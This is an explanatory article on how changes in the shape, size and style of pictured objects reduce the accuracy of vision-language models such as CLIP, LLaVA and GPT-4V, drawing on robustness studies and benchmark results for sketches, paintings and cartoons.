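# How changes in the shape, size and style of pictured objects degrade vision-language models

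## What semantic variation is and how a loss of accuracy is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model trained on images and text together. People use VLMs to label photographs, search image collections and answer questions about pictures. The training images mostly show objects in their ordinary form, such as a dog with four legs, photographed in daylight and filling a good part of the frame. Users also give the models pictures of cartoon dogs, distant dogs and dogs that have lost a leg. People recognise these dogs at once, but the models are often less accurate on them. Yang, Montague and colleagues note in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) that such shifts occur in real applications of VLMs.

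Semantic variation is a change in a nameable property of what an image shows, such as shape, size or style, that still lets a person find the correct answer. How such a change causes an error depends on how the model works.

### Contrastive and generative models

A contrastive model matches pictures to texts. The best-known one is OpenAI's CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, networks that each turn their input into a vector called an embedding. In every training step, the model receives a batch of N pairs, which gives N × N combinations of image and text, of which N are real pairs and N² − N are mismatches. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatches.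 Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image has one right text and 32,767 wrong ones.

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. To classify an image, the user puts each candidate class into a sentence such as "A photo of a mug", and the text encoder embeds the sentences. The model then returns the class c whose text embedding u_c lies closest to the image embedding z:

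prediction = the class c with the largest ⟨z, u_c⟩

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the particular task. Suppose a photograph of a mug has a similarity of 0.29 to the mug sentence and 0.24 to the bowl sentence. The model multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and converts the results into probabilities. With a factor of 100 and only these two classes, "mug" gets 99.3%. A photograph of a mug without a handle might have similarities of 0.26 to the mug sentence and 0.27 to the bowl sentence. "Bowl" would then get 73%, although each similarity has changed by only 0.03.

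An odd-looking object lowers accuracy only when its embedding ends up closer to a wrong text than to the right one, so accuracy depends on the texts as well as the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% in accuracy by writing "A photo of a mug" instead of "mug", and another 3.5% by averaging over 80 wordings. A comparison of usual and unusual images therefore has to keep the wording fixed.

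A generative VLM, also called a multimodal large language model, answers questions about an image in free text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built a simple one, LLaVA, by joining CLIP's image encoder to an existing language model. LLaVA crops the picture to a square and divides it into 576 patches, a procedure that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) sets out step by step. The encoder produces a feature vector for each patch. A trained matrix W converts these features Z into vectors H of the same length as the language model's word embeddings:

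H = W · Z

The language model receives these 576 "visual tokens" and the words of the question as one sequence, and generates the answer token by token. Each token's probability depends on the image, the question and the answer tokens already generated. Patterns that the language model learned from text can therefore affect its answer about a picture.

Newer systems connect the two halves in other ways. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of design. Some project the visual features, as LLaVA does, some use learned queries to extract and compress them, and others mix image and text inside several layers of the language model. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL combines two of these ideas. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and the system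 adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model.

Many generative VLMs start from a contrastively trained encoder. If that encoder drops a detail, the language model cannot recover it from the image. Liu and colleagues left CLIP's encoder unchanged throughout training, whereas the Qwen team trained its encoder further along with the rest of the model. A weakness in CLIP is therefore a reason to suspect the same weakness in a generative VLM with a similar encoder, but the suspicion still needs testing.

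### Distribution shift, and two meanings of "semantic"

Let x stand for an image and y for its correct label. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y). In a covariate shift the images differ but the rule that links image to label does not. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as

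P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

Crayon drawings of cats may be rare in one collection and common in another, but "cat" is the right label for them in both.

*Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on how models learn representations, further divides covariate shift into two types. In the first, the test data include kinds of images that were absent from training. In the second, called subpopulation shift, the kinds of images stay the same and only their proportions change. *Contextures* concentrates on subpopulation shift, arguing that people rarely apply a large pretrained model to a completely new distribution without first training it further on data from that distribution. This argument is weaker for VLMs, since zero-shot classification skips that further training.

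Changes in shape can break the condition that P(y | x) stays the same. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a cook can fold a gyoza, a Japanese dumpling, into a triangle and it remains a gyoza. But if the shape changes enough, a diner who sees only the photograph will say "samosa", and the image no longer has a settled correct answer. Semantic variation ends at that point, and only people's answers can establish where it is.

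Much of the technical literature uses the similar phrase "semantic shift" for something else, the appearance of new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as two independent axes. For example, a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term the same way, and Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, express it as two label sets with no member in common. By that convention, a cartoon cat is a covariate shift. Yang and colleagues, however, use the heading "Semantic Shift Model" for a passage about properties that change while the class stays the same. Lin and colleagues also doubt that the new-class definition suits VLMs, because a model trained on open-ended web text has no finite list of classes from which one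 could be missing.

### Shape, size, style and setting

Shape variation changes an object's outline or parts, as when a mug has lost its handle. Size variation changes how much of the image the object covers. A bunch of keys in a photograph of a whole kitchen might cover 50 × 40 pixels of a 1,000 × 1,000 image, a relative size (object area divided by image area) of 0.2%. Relative size differs from physical size, since a giant mug outside a café and an ordinary one on a desk can take up the same share of an image. Style variation changes how the object is depicted, for instance when a cat appears in a child's crayon drawing instead of a photograph.

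Real photographs seldom vary in only one property, and setting and viewpoint often change along with shape, size and style. A sofa on the pavement has its usual shape in an unusual place. A bicycle photographed from directly above has an unusual outline, because the viewpoint reduces its wheels to two thin strips.

Unlike semantic variation, noise and blur degrade the picture without changing the depicted object. An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation from the model itself to make it fail, and usually keeps the altered image x′ within a small distance of the original, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so that people don't notice the change. Yang and colleagues observe that most methods for proving that a model is robust cover only small pixel changes of this sort, while others handle geometric changes such as rotation. A crayon drawing of a cat differs from a photograph of one in nearly every pixel,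 so a guarantee for small pixel changes does not cover it. Children make such drawings without trying to exploit a model's weaknesses.

Size is harder to separate from resolution, because an object that covers few pixels also loses detail. A low score on small objects may therefore reflect poor resolution as much as smallness.

### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, which is the accuracy on usual images minus the accuracy on unusual ones, in percentage points. A model that is right on 95% of usual images and 60% of unusual ones has a gap of 35 points. The relative loss is the gap divided by the accuracy on usual images, here 35/95 or about 37%. The two measures can rank models differently. A weaker model with accuracies of 70% and 40% has a smaller gap, 30 points, but a larger relative loss, about 43%.

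The significance of a drop in accuracy also depends on the score expected from guessing. Random guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, so a fall from 95% to 60% removes 35 of the 45 points that the model had above chance. The same drop is a smaller loss on a test with a thousand possible answers, where guesses are rarely correct.

A difference in accuracy between two separate collections of images can also mislead. A set of sketches and a set of photographs may differ in which animals they contain, how tightly the pictures are cropped and how carefully they were labelled. Paired images remove much of the effect of these differences by showing the same object twice with one property changed. Researchers often edit the first image to make the second, which is called a counterfactual image, such as a dog with five legs.

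Comparing results pair by pair also gives more information than comparing two averages. Suppose that in 200 pairs a model is right only on the usual version 60 times and only on the altered version 10 times. Accuracy drops by (60 − 10)/200, or 25 percentage points, but the alteration changed whether the model was right in 70 pairs, or 35% of them. The 10 cases in which the alteration helped can't be seen from the averages alone.

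Editing an image can leave a smeared edge or an impossible shadow, and the model may respond to that flaw instead of the intended change, such as an added fifth leg. A useful control is an edit of similar extent that doesn't change the property being tested. People also need to answer the questions about the edited images, because otherwise a low score could mean that the edit made the question unanswerable.

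### Usual, unusual and "out of distribution"

Researchers often describe unusual images as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Outsiders cannot check this directly for most VLMs. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which presents an open model together with its 85 million pretraining images, notes that the developers of the best-performing models publish neither their training data nor their code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. None adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit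 and Gahntz, 2026) found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026. Even a good summary would probably be too coarse to show how many images of a specific kind, such as crayon drawings of cats, a model had trained on.

What counts as rare also varies between models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen team grouped its training images by their embeddings, looked for thinly covered regions and added data there. A kind of picture that was scarce in CLIP's 2021 training set may be plentiful in a later model's.

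To judge whether their test images are out-of-distribution, Lin and colleagues compare them with the training data for open models. For closed models, they check whether accuracy is lower on the suspect images than on ordinary ones, and take a drop about as large as in open models as evidence that the images are out-of-distribution. This is a defensible working rule, but the label cannot then explain the drop, because the drop was the evidence for the label. Bad labels or very small objects would also lower accuracy, whatever the training data contained. "Unusual" is a safer description because anyone can judge it from the picture.

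### From a gap to a loss in use

A gap does not by itself give the number of errors a user will meet. Let p be the share of unusual images among those a model receives. Its overall accuracy is then

A = (1 − p) × A_usual + p × A_unusual

For the model with 95% on usual forms and 60% on unusual ones:

| Share of unusual images | Overall accuracy | Loss compared with 95% | Share of all errors that fall on unusual images |
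|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.25% | 1.75 points | 30% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 10.5 points | 77% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 17.5 points | 89% |

The model and its two accuracies are the same in every row. Only the mix of images changes, which is called a subpopulation shift. The loss is p times the gap between the two accuracies, so a small gap can lower overall accuracy more than a large one if it affects more images. A 10-point gap on 30% of images lowers accuracy by 3 points, while a 35-point gap on 5% of images lowers it by 1.75. A test set built so that half its images are unusual gives an accuracy of 77.5%, which applies to real use only where half the images are also unusual.

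The calculation weighs all errors equally, which may be wrong when some errors, such as missing a pedestrian, are more serious than others, such as misnaming a mug. It also averages over users. If drawings are the unusual form, p is 1 for an illustrator who works only with drawings, and the relevant accuracy is 60%. A benchmark can measure the accuracy gap, but estimating p requires sampling the images that a deployed model receives, and p will differ between a museum's archive of prints and a supermarket checkout.

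## Style: CLIP on sketches and cartoons, and what its training data contained

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, recognised objects in sketches, paintings and cartoons far more often than earlier classifiers that matched it on photographs. Later experiments that controlled the training data of such models suggest this was because large web collections of images already contain millions of drawings and paintings. Many researchers had taken the result to mean that CLIP could apply what it had learned about objects to styles missing from its training data.

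### Three sets of test images

ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, mostly photographs, in 1,000 classes. For years researchers trained classifiers on it and tested them on other collections that use the same class names.

ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R (the R stands for "rendition") has 30,000 images from 200 of those classes in a wider range of styles, including cartoons, paintings, embroidery, sculptures and toys. Both sets were compiled from existing pictures. ObjectNet consists of about 50,000 photographs that crowd workers took of household objects, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. It varies pose and setting but not style. Of its 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet. These counts come from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026),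 a paper on making VLMs resist adversarial perturbations.

ImageNet-R has only 200 possible answers, so accuracy on it is not directly comparable with accuracy on all of ImageNet. A fair comparison restricts the ordinary photographs to the same 200 classes.

The class descriptions also differ between the sets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* uses "This is a sketch of a [class]" for ImageNet-Sketch and "This is an artistic rendering of [class]" for ImageNet-R. Both descriptions name the style of the picture. Someone searching a mixed collection of photographs and drawings can't match the wording to each image, so accuracy there may be lower.

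### Effective robustness

Classifiers that are better on ordinary photographs also tend to be better on unusual images, so a new model may beat an old one on sketches simply because it is more accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure called effective robustness to separate general accuracy from robustness to unusual images.

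They gave an example with two invented models. Model A scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B gets slightly more of the shifted images right, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A. Ranking the two by accuracy on shifted images would hide this difference.

Taori and colleagues collected 204 ImageNet classifiers. They plotted each one's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on ordinary ones and fitted a curve β to the 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness. The effective robustness ρ of a model f is its accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy that the curve predicts for it:

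ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

The curve becomes a straight line when each accuracy a is converted to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). This conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the line can never predict an accuracy below 0% or above 100%. The line accounts for 95% of the variation between standard models on ObjectNet, and nearly all of it on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set.

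CLIP's result on sketches can serve as a worked case. One version of CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. A ResNet-101, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, also scored 76.2% on ImageNet but only 25.2% on the sketches. If the ResNet lies on the curve, then β(76.2%) = 25.2%, and CLIP's effective robustness is

ρ = 60.2 − 25.2 = 35.0 percentage points

CLIP's accuracy gap, by contrast, is 76.2 − 60.2 = 16.0 points.

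A change to a model can raise its effective robustness, ρ, even while lowering its accuracy on both shifted and unshifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also recorded relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that an intervention causes. A useful intervention has to improve both measures.

In tests that predate CLIP, only training on larger and more varied data improved effective robustness (ρ) on several natural shifts, though unevenly. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google gained nothing (ρ = −0.23). The natural shifts tested did not include ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R.

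### The 2021 comparison

OpenAI's announcement of CLIP lists the scores of this ResNet-101 beside the zero-shot scores of a large CLIP model.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
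| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The last row needs caution because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a similar network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. The other differences are also very large, and nobody had seen any close to that size from a change of architecture or training method alone.

Radford and colleagues claimed that CLIP shrinks the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. In the table, the loss falls by 69% on ImageNet-Sketch (from 51.0 points to 16.0) and by 49% on ImageNetV2 (from 11.9 to 6.1). It appears to fall by 91% on ObjectNet (from 43.6 to 3.9), but this figure is too favourable because the ObjectNet score covers only the 113 shared classes, while the ImageNet score covers 1,000. A shorter list of classes probably also helps to explain why CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, so the table does not show that CLIP recognises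 art more accurately than photographs.

The two models have similar ImageNet accuracy but differ in almost every other way. CLIP was trained on far more images, from different sources, and it learned from sentences instead of class labels, with a different loss function. We can't tell from the table which of these differences produced the improvement.

Radford and colleagues cautioned that CLIP's training data included a good deal of creative content, which would help it with renditions. They also reported that CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy dataset. A simple statistical classifier working on the raw pixels did better. When they searched CLIP's training data for pictures resembling MNIST digits, they found almost none. CLIP's success on paintings and failure on digits suggest that its performance depends on which kinds of images it was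 trained on, but testing this requires training new models on different data.

### Testing language, size and the loss function

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from text, using text descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss.

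To test the effect of learning from text, Fang and colleagues needed the same images with both class labels and ordinary captions. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written there. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and the recovered text contains the class name for 94% of them. Fang and colleagues then trained one model on the images and captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with class labels only.

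The caption-trained model reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. The label-trained model scored higher on both, at 48.7% and 10.8%, so comparing their sketch scores directly would be unfair. But Fang and colleagues also trained label-only models on parts of the data. The model trained on 30% of the images scored 29.3% on ImageNet and 3.6% on the sketches, and the one trained on 40% scored 33.8% and 4.7%. Interpolating between them suggests that a label-trained model with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 4.1% on sketches. The caption-trained model scored only 2.7%, so learning from captions gave it no advantage there. On ImageNet-R it also scored below the interpolated value, at 10.9% against 11.9%, but on ObjectNet it scored above it, at 9.1% against 6.9%. All these scores are low, and differences of one or two points between such weak models mean little, but none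 of the differences is close to the 35-point advantage of OpenAI's model.

Since 463,622 captions might be too few for the benefits of language to appear, Fang and colleagues repeated the training with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP model, which had already learned from 400 million captions. With this encoder held fixed, accuracy rose to 38.3% on ImageNet and 5.0% on the sketches. The improvement on sketches was no larger than expected from the improvement on ImageNet.

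Fang and colleagues also tried to get CLIP's robustness with hardly any language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million Flickr images with English text. A CLIP model that other researchers had trained on this set scored 37.9% on ImageNet and 19.9% on average over the shifted sets. Fang and colleagues started instead from an image encoder trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR. SimCLR makes two altered copies of a picture, for example with different crops, and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names to label 1.7 million of the images, and trained a classifier on those. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on the shifted sets, nearly the same as CLIP. Both models were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

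The other possible causes did not explain CLIP's effective robustness either. Training on a random part of a dataset lowered accuracy but moved the model along the same curve, so the number of images is not the reason. In more than a hundred experiments with different class descriptions, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness.

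The remaining explanation is the kind of images in the training data. This conclusion rests partly on elimination, but the comparison between YFCC-15M and ImageNet supports it directly, since models trained on YFCC-15M were more robust whether or not they learned from captions. Fang and colleagues could not retrain a model on OpenAI's own data, which the company has not released. The explanation is also broad. YFCC-15M and the web may contain more varied photographs than ImageNet, from which a model learns what a dog looks like under any conditions, or they may just contain more drawings of dogs.

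### Training CLIP without drawings

In an earlier study from 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested one version of the second explanation. They removed the training images most similar to those in the test sets, retrained CLIP, and found that it still did well on sketches and renditions. CLIP had therefore not merely memorised the test images or close copies of them. But removing the near-duplicates of one sketch of a violin leaves other sketches in the training data. The group later found that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset still consisted of renditions.

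Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore set out to remove the style as a whole. They worked with LAION-400M, an open collection of image-text pairs from the web, and first reduced it to about 200 million images by dropping duplicates. The filtering then went as follows:

1. One annotator sorted 19,000 randomly chosen LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. The main criterion was texture. Pictures that preserve fine surface detail, such as photographs and realistic computer graphics, counted as natural. Those with flat or simplified surfaces, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, counted as renditions. Collages and other mixtures went into the ambiguous group.
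2. The group trained several automatic classifiers on 13,000 of these labelled images and kept the best one for detecting natural images and the best one for detecting renditions.
3. They set each classifier's threshold so high that 98% of the images it accepted in a validation sample were correct.
4. They applied both to the 200 million images. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million.

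Because the threshold is strict, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the validation sample, and nearly two thirds of LAION ended up in neither set. This is acceptable here because a drawing wrongly included in LAION-Natural harms the experiment more than a photograph left out.

The same check showed that the usual test sets also contain natural images. In hand-labelled samples of 1,000 images each, ImageNet-Sketch contained 49 natural images and ImageNet-R contained 22, with another 119 ambiguous ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used their classifiers to make cleaned versions, which keep 34,564 of the images in ImageNet-Sketch and 15,847, or about half, of those in ImageNet-R.

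They then trained small CLIP models from scratch on equally large sets with different contents. The scores below are averages over the cleaned test sets. These include the ImageNet family and DomainNet, which shows its classes as photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles.

| Training data, about 57 million images each | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
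|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP recognises fewer than half as many renditions when its training data contains none. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raises accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowers accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on renditions in the original, uncleaned test sets, where stray photographs inflated its score.

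The group repeated the comparison with training sets of 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural images classified natural images about as accurately as a model trained on a random LAION sample, but its accuracy on most rendition sets was only about 40% of the other model's.

On ObjectNet, which belongs to the natural group, the models trained on LAION-Natural kept the effective robustness of ordinary CLIP. The 2021 table therefore seems to combine two effects. Training on varied photographs is enough to make CLIP more robust than an ImageNet classifier to objects in odd positions and rooms, but most of the benefit on sketches and cartoons comes from having sketches and cartoons in the training data.

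### New styles or familiar ones?

These results are strong evidence against the idea that CLIP generalises freely to new styles, but they don't show that it can't generalise at all. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with 200 or more classes, so a model can learn something about drawings from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models with more natural images in their training data needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs evidently teach useful features, but a model needs some drawings before it can use them well.

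Some of the 17.8% may come from renditions that the filter missed, so a model that had never seen a drawing might do worse. In a held-out test, 5% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural belonged to another group. The share in LAION-Natural is probably smaller, because natural images are more common in LAION than in that test, but even 1% of its 57 million images would be about 570,000.

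The filter changed more than the style, but its other effects probably don't explain the loss of accuracy on renditions. Some kinds of object are drawn more often than photographed, and the number of images per class was not controlled, so LAION-Natural might contain too few examples of the tested classes. But if this were the main cause, accuracy on natural images of those classes should have fallen too, and it did not. The filter also removed nearly all ambiguous images, which are common in a random LAION sample and sometimes combine a photograph with a drawing. This effect is harder to rule out, but the mixed training sets also left out most ambiguous images, and the models trained on them were as good on renditions as the model trained on the random sample.

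The small scale of the training is a more serious limit. The largest training set had 57 million images, a seventh as many as OpenAI used, and the best model recognised only about 40% of natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that the result should hold at larger scales because the ratio stayed near 0.4 from 4 to 57 million images, which is reasonable evidence but still an extrapolation. LAION is also only a stand-in for OpenAI's unpublished data. The group estimates that between 8% and 14% of LAION's images are renditions, compared with about 1% or less of ImageNet's training set.

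The definition of a rendition also limits the conclusion. Because the criterion was texture, a photograph of a carved wooden duck could count as natural or ambiguous, although it counts as a rendition in ImageNet-R. The experiment is therefore informative about drawings, paintings and graphics, but much less so about sculptures and toys.

It also leaves open whether CLIP can combine a familiar style with a familiar object in a new way. Suppose a model has seen sketches of many animals and photographs of toasters, but no sketch of a toaster. If it recognises a sketched toaster, it has generalised in a useful sense, even though it had already seen both the style and the object. Testing this would require removing the sketches of some classes and keeping those of others, whereas LAION-Natural removes drawings of everything.

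CLIP's embeddings offer a little more evidence. In one method for sorting images by style, the group left the encoder unchanged, averaged the embeddings of the labelled images in each category, and assigned every new image to the nearest average. The method correctly identified 80% of the natural images in ImageNet's validation set and 95% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, but only 32% of the renditions among DomainNet's infographics. CLIP's embeddings therefore retain a picture's style as well as its content. A sketched dog and a photographed dog have different embeddings, although both can be closest to the embedding of the text "dog". This fits a model that learned to connect the word with both kinds of picture, but it doesn't prove that CLIP works this way, because an embedding could record style and still represent the object in a way that carries over to new styles.

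Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that the best average performance over natural images and renditions came from training sets with one to three natural images for every rendition, although one of their figure captions reverses the ratio. Under either ratio, a modest number of drawings in the training data helps a lot. The same may not hold for generative VLMs that answer questions about artistic pictures.

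### Scores since 2021

Newer contrastive models are better than CLIP on ordinary photographs. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), they reach 83–85% on ImageNet without further training, compared with 77.0% for a large CLIP model. On a cleaner version of the same test set, the newer models reach 91–93% and CLIP reaches 87.1%, so about ten points of CLIP's apparent error disappear. The curve of Taori and colleagues suggests that the newer models should also score higher on sketches, simply because they are better classifiers. But if their developers have also added drawings to the training data, we can learn little from a high score on ImageNet-Sketch about how the models handle styles that are still missing.

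Another approach, test-time adaptation, leaves CLIP's training unchanged and adjusts the model during use, using the unlabelled images it receives. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 such methods on a mid-sized CLIP model. Without adaptation, the model scored 66.7% on ImageNet, 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

The best method on ImageNet-R was TPS, which shifts the text embedding of each class and reached 79.3%. The best on ImageNet-Sketch was OnZeta, which estimates how common each class is from the incoming images and reached 52.1%, a gain of 6 points. But OnZeta also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, to 71.1%, so the gap between photographs and sketches only narrowed from 20.6 points to 19.1. With TPS, the gap was 20.0 points. These methods somewhat improve CLIP's accuracy overall but do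 little to fix its particular weakness on sketches. One of them, BCA, improved accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-R but lowered it on sketches by 10 points.

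## Style in free-text answers: does a larger shift mean a larger loss?

Generative VLMs also make more mistakes on drawings and paintings than on photographs. They can mislabel a drawing, which is the only mistake CLIP can make, but they can also miscount the animals in it or describe a chair that isn't there. Whether such errors increase as pictures look less like ordinary photographs depends on how one measures the difference.

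### Paintings, X-rays and road scenes

*BenchLMM* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested ten generative models on three groups of images (artistic, sensor and application), each with five styles. The artistic group has 100 pictures in each style. In one painting of seven elephants, GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model, counted five.

Cai and colleagues scored each answer by giving it to ChatGPT with the correct answer and asking for a number from 0.0 (totally wrong) to 1.0 (totally right). The percentages below are averages of these scores, which allow partial credit, so they are not quite accuracies.

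| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Cartoons | Tattoos | Paintings | Handmade items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 81.5% | 64.7% | 63.3% | 68.3% | 58.2% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.6% | 63.3% | 62.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% | 56.6% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 72.7% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 61.4% | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| Mean of all ten models | 66.4% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.5% | 47.9% | 47.5% |

All ten models had a lower average score across the artistic styles than on photographs. GPT-4V lost 18.9 points, and MiniGPT4-v2 lost the most, 30.9. A model that did better on photographs did not always do better on art. The smaller version of InstructBLIP scored higher than the larger one on photographs (73.9% to 72.7%) but lower on art (55.3% to 58.9%).

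Sketches have the highest mean score of the five styles, although they usually lack colour and surface texture. Paintings have both and rank near the bottom. But with 100 pictures per style, chance can easily move a model's score by five points, and the styles differ in what the pictures show and what the questions ask. The table is good evidence that models score lower on art, but weak evidence of which style is hardest.

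The sensor and application groups change more than style. The sensor group contains infrared pictures, luggage X-rays, and medical X-rays, MRI and CT scans. GPT-4V scored 55.0% on the infrared pictures and 50.0% on the luggage, and refused to answer questions about the medical scans. Answering those questions requires recognising organs or diseases, which many people could not do either. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that finding a knife or a gun in a suitcase takes only common knowledge, so the low scores on luggage must come from the X-ray images themselves. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone who knows what a gun is may still fail to spot one in an X-ray, which is why security staff train for it.

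Only the artistic group comes close to isolating style. The application group includes satellite images, household robots, video games, product defects and road scenes. GPT-4V scored only 35.8% on the road scenes, but these are ordinary photographs taken from cars, with questions about whether the car should turn or go straight. The low score is therefore no evidence that the model has trouble with unfamiliar styles.

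For a closer comparison, Cai and colleagues had the image generator DALL-E 3 redraw the photographs in the five artistic styles. LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 74.6% on the photographs to an average of 57.1% on the copies, and InstructBLIP-13B fell from 72.7% to 64.0%. Of the five styles, LLaVA did best on sketches, at 68.8%, while InstructBLIP did worst on them, at 53.8%. The copies keep a similar layout, but redrawing can add or remove objects, such as a fork on a dinner table, and so change the correct answer to a question about how many there are.

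Telling the models to determine a picture's style before answering recovered part of the loss. In tests by Cai and colleagues, this instruction raised LLaVA's average on the original artistic pictures by 5.8 points and InstructBLIP's by 3.6. The image encoders had not changed, so the language models must already have been receiving some of the information needed for the right answers without using it. The instruction might also help with photographs, in which case the gap would narrow by less than these figures suggest.

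### The same scenes in five styles

Li, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SAVER*, made a more careful set of matched pictures. They started with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and chose those with at least five such objects. A style-transfer program then turned each photograph into a cartoon, a video-game scene, graffiti, a painting and a sketch. After removing poor copies by hand, they had 1,800 images.

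Thirteen models described the images in detail. Li and colleagues counted each mentioned object that was not in the scene as a hallucination, the usual term for content that a model makes up. The table gives the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinations for four of the models.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Paintings | Game scenes | Graffiti | Cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
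| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% | 7.9% | 13.1% | 13.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.8% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 14.8% | 13.2% |

All 13 models invented a larger share of objects in each of the five styles than in photographs, and twelve invented a larger share in cartoons than in sketches. Here too, losing colour and texture in sketches did less harm than one might expect. Cartoons may be harder because they exaggerate objects' shapes, but the style-transfer program may also have altered objects more in the cartoon versions. If it turned a bottle into something like a vase, a model that mentioned a vase would lose marks for a correct description. The manual check makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

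Results are less uniform on a second measure, the share of descriptions with at least one made-up object. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, this share fell from 18.3% on photographs to 13.3% on sketches, even though the share of mentioned objects that were made up rose slightly. Its descriptions of sketches may have included fewer objects, leaving fewer chances for an error in each one.

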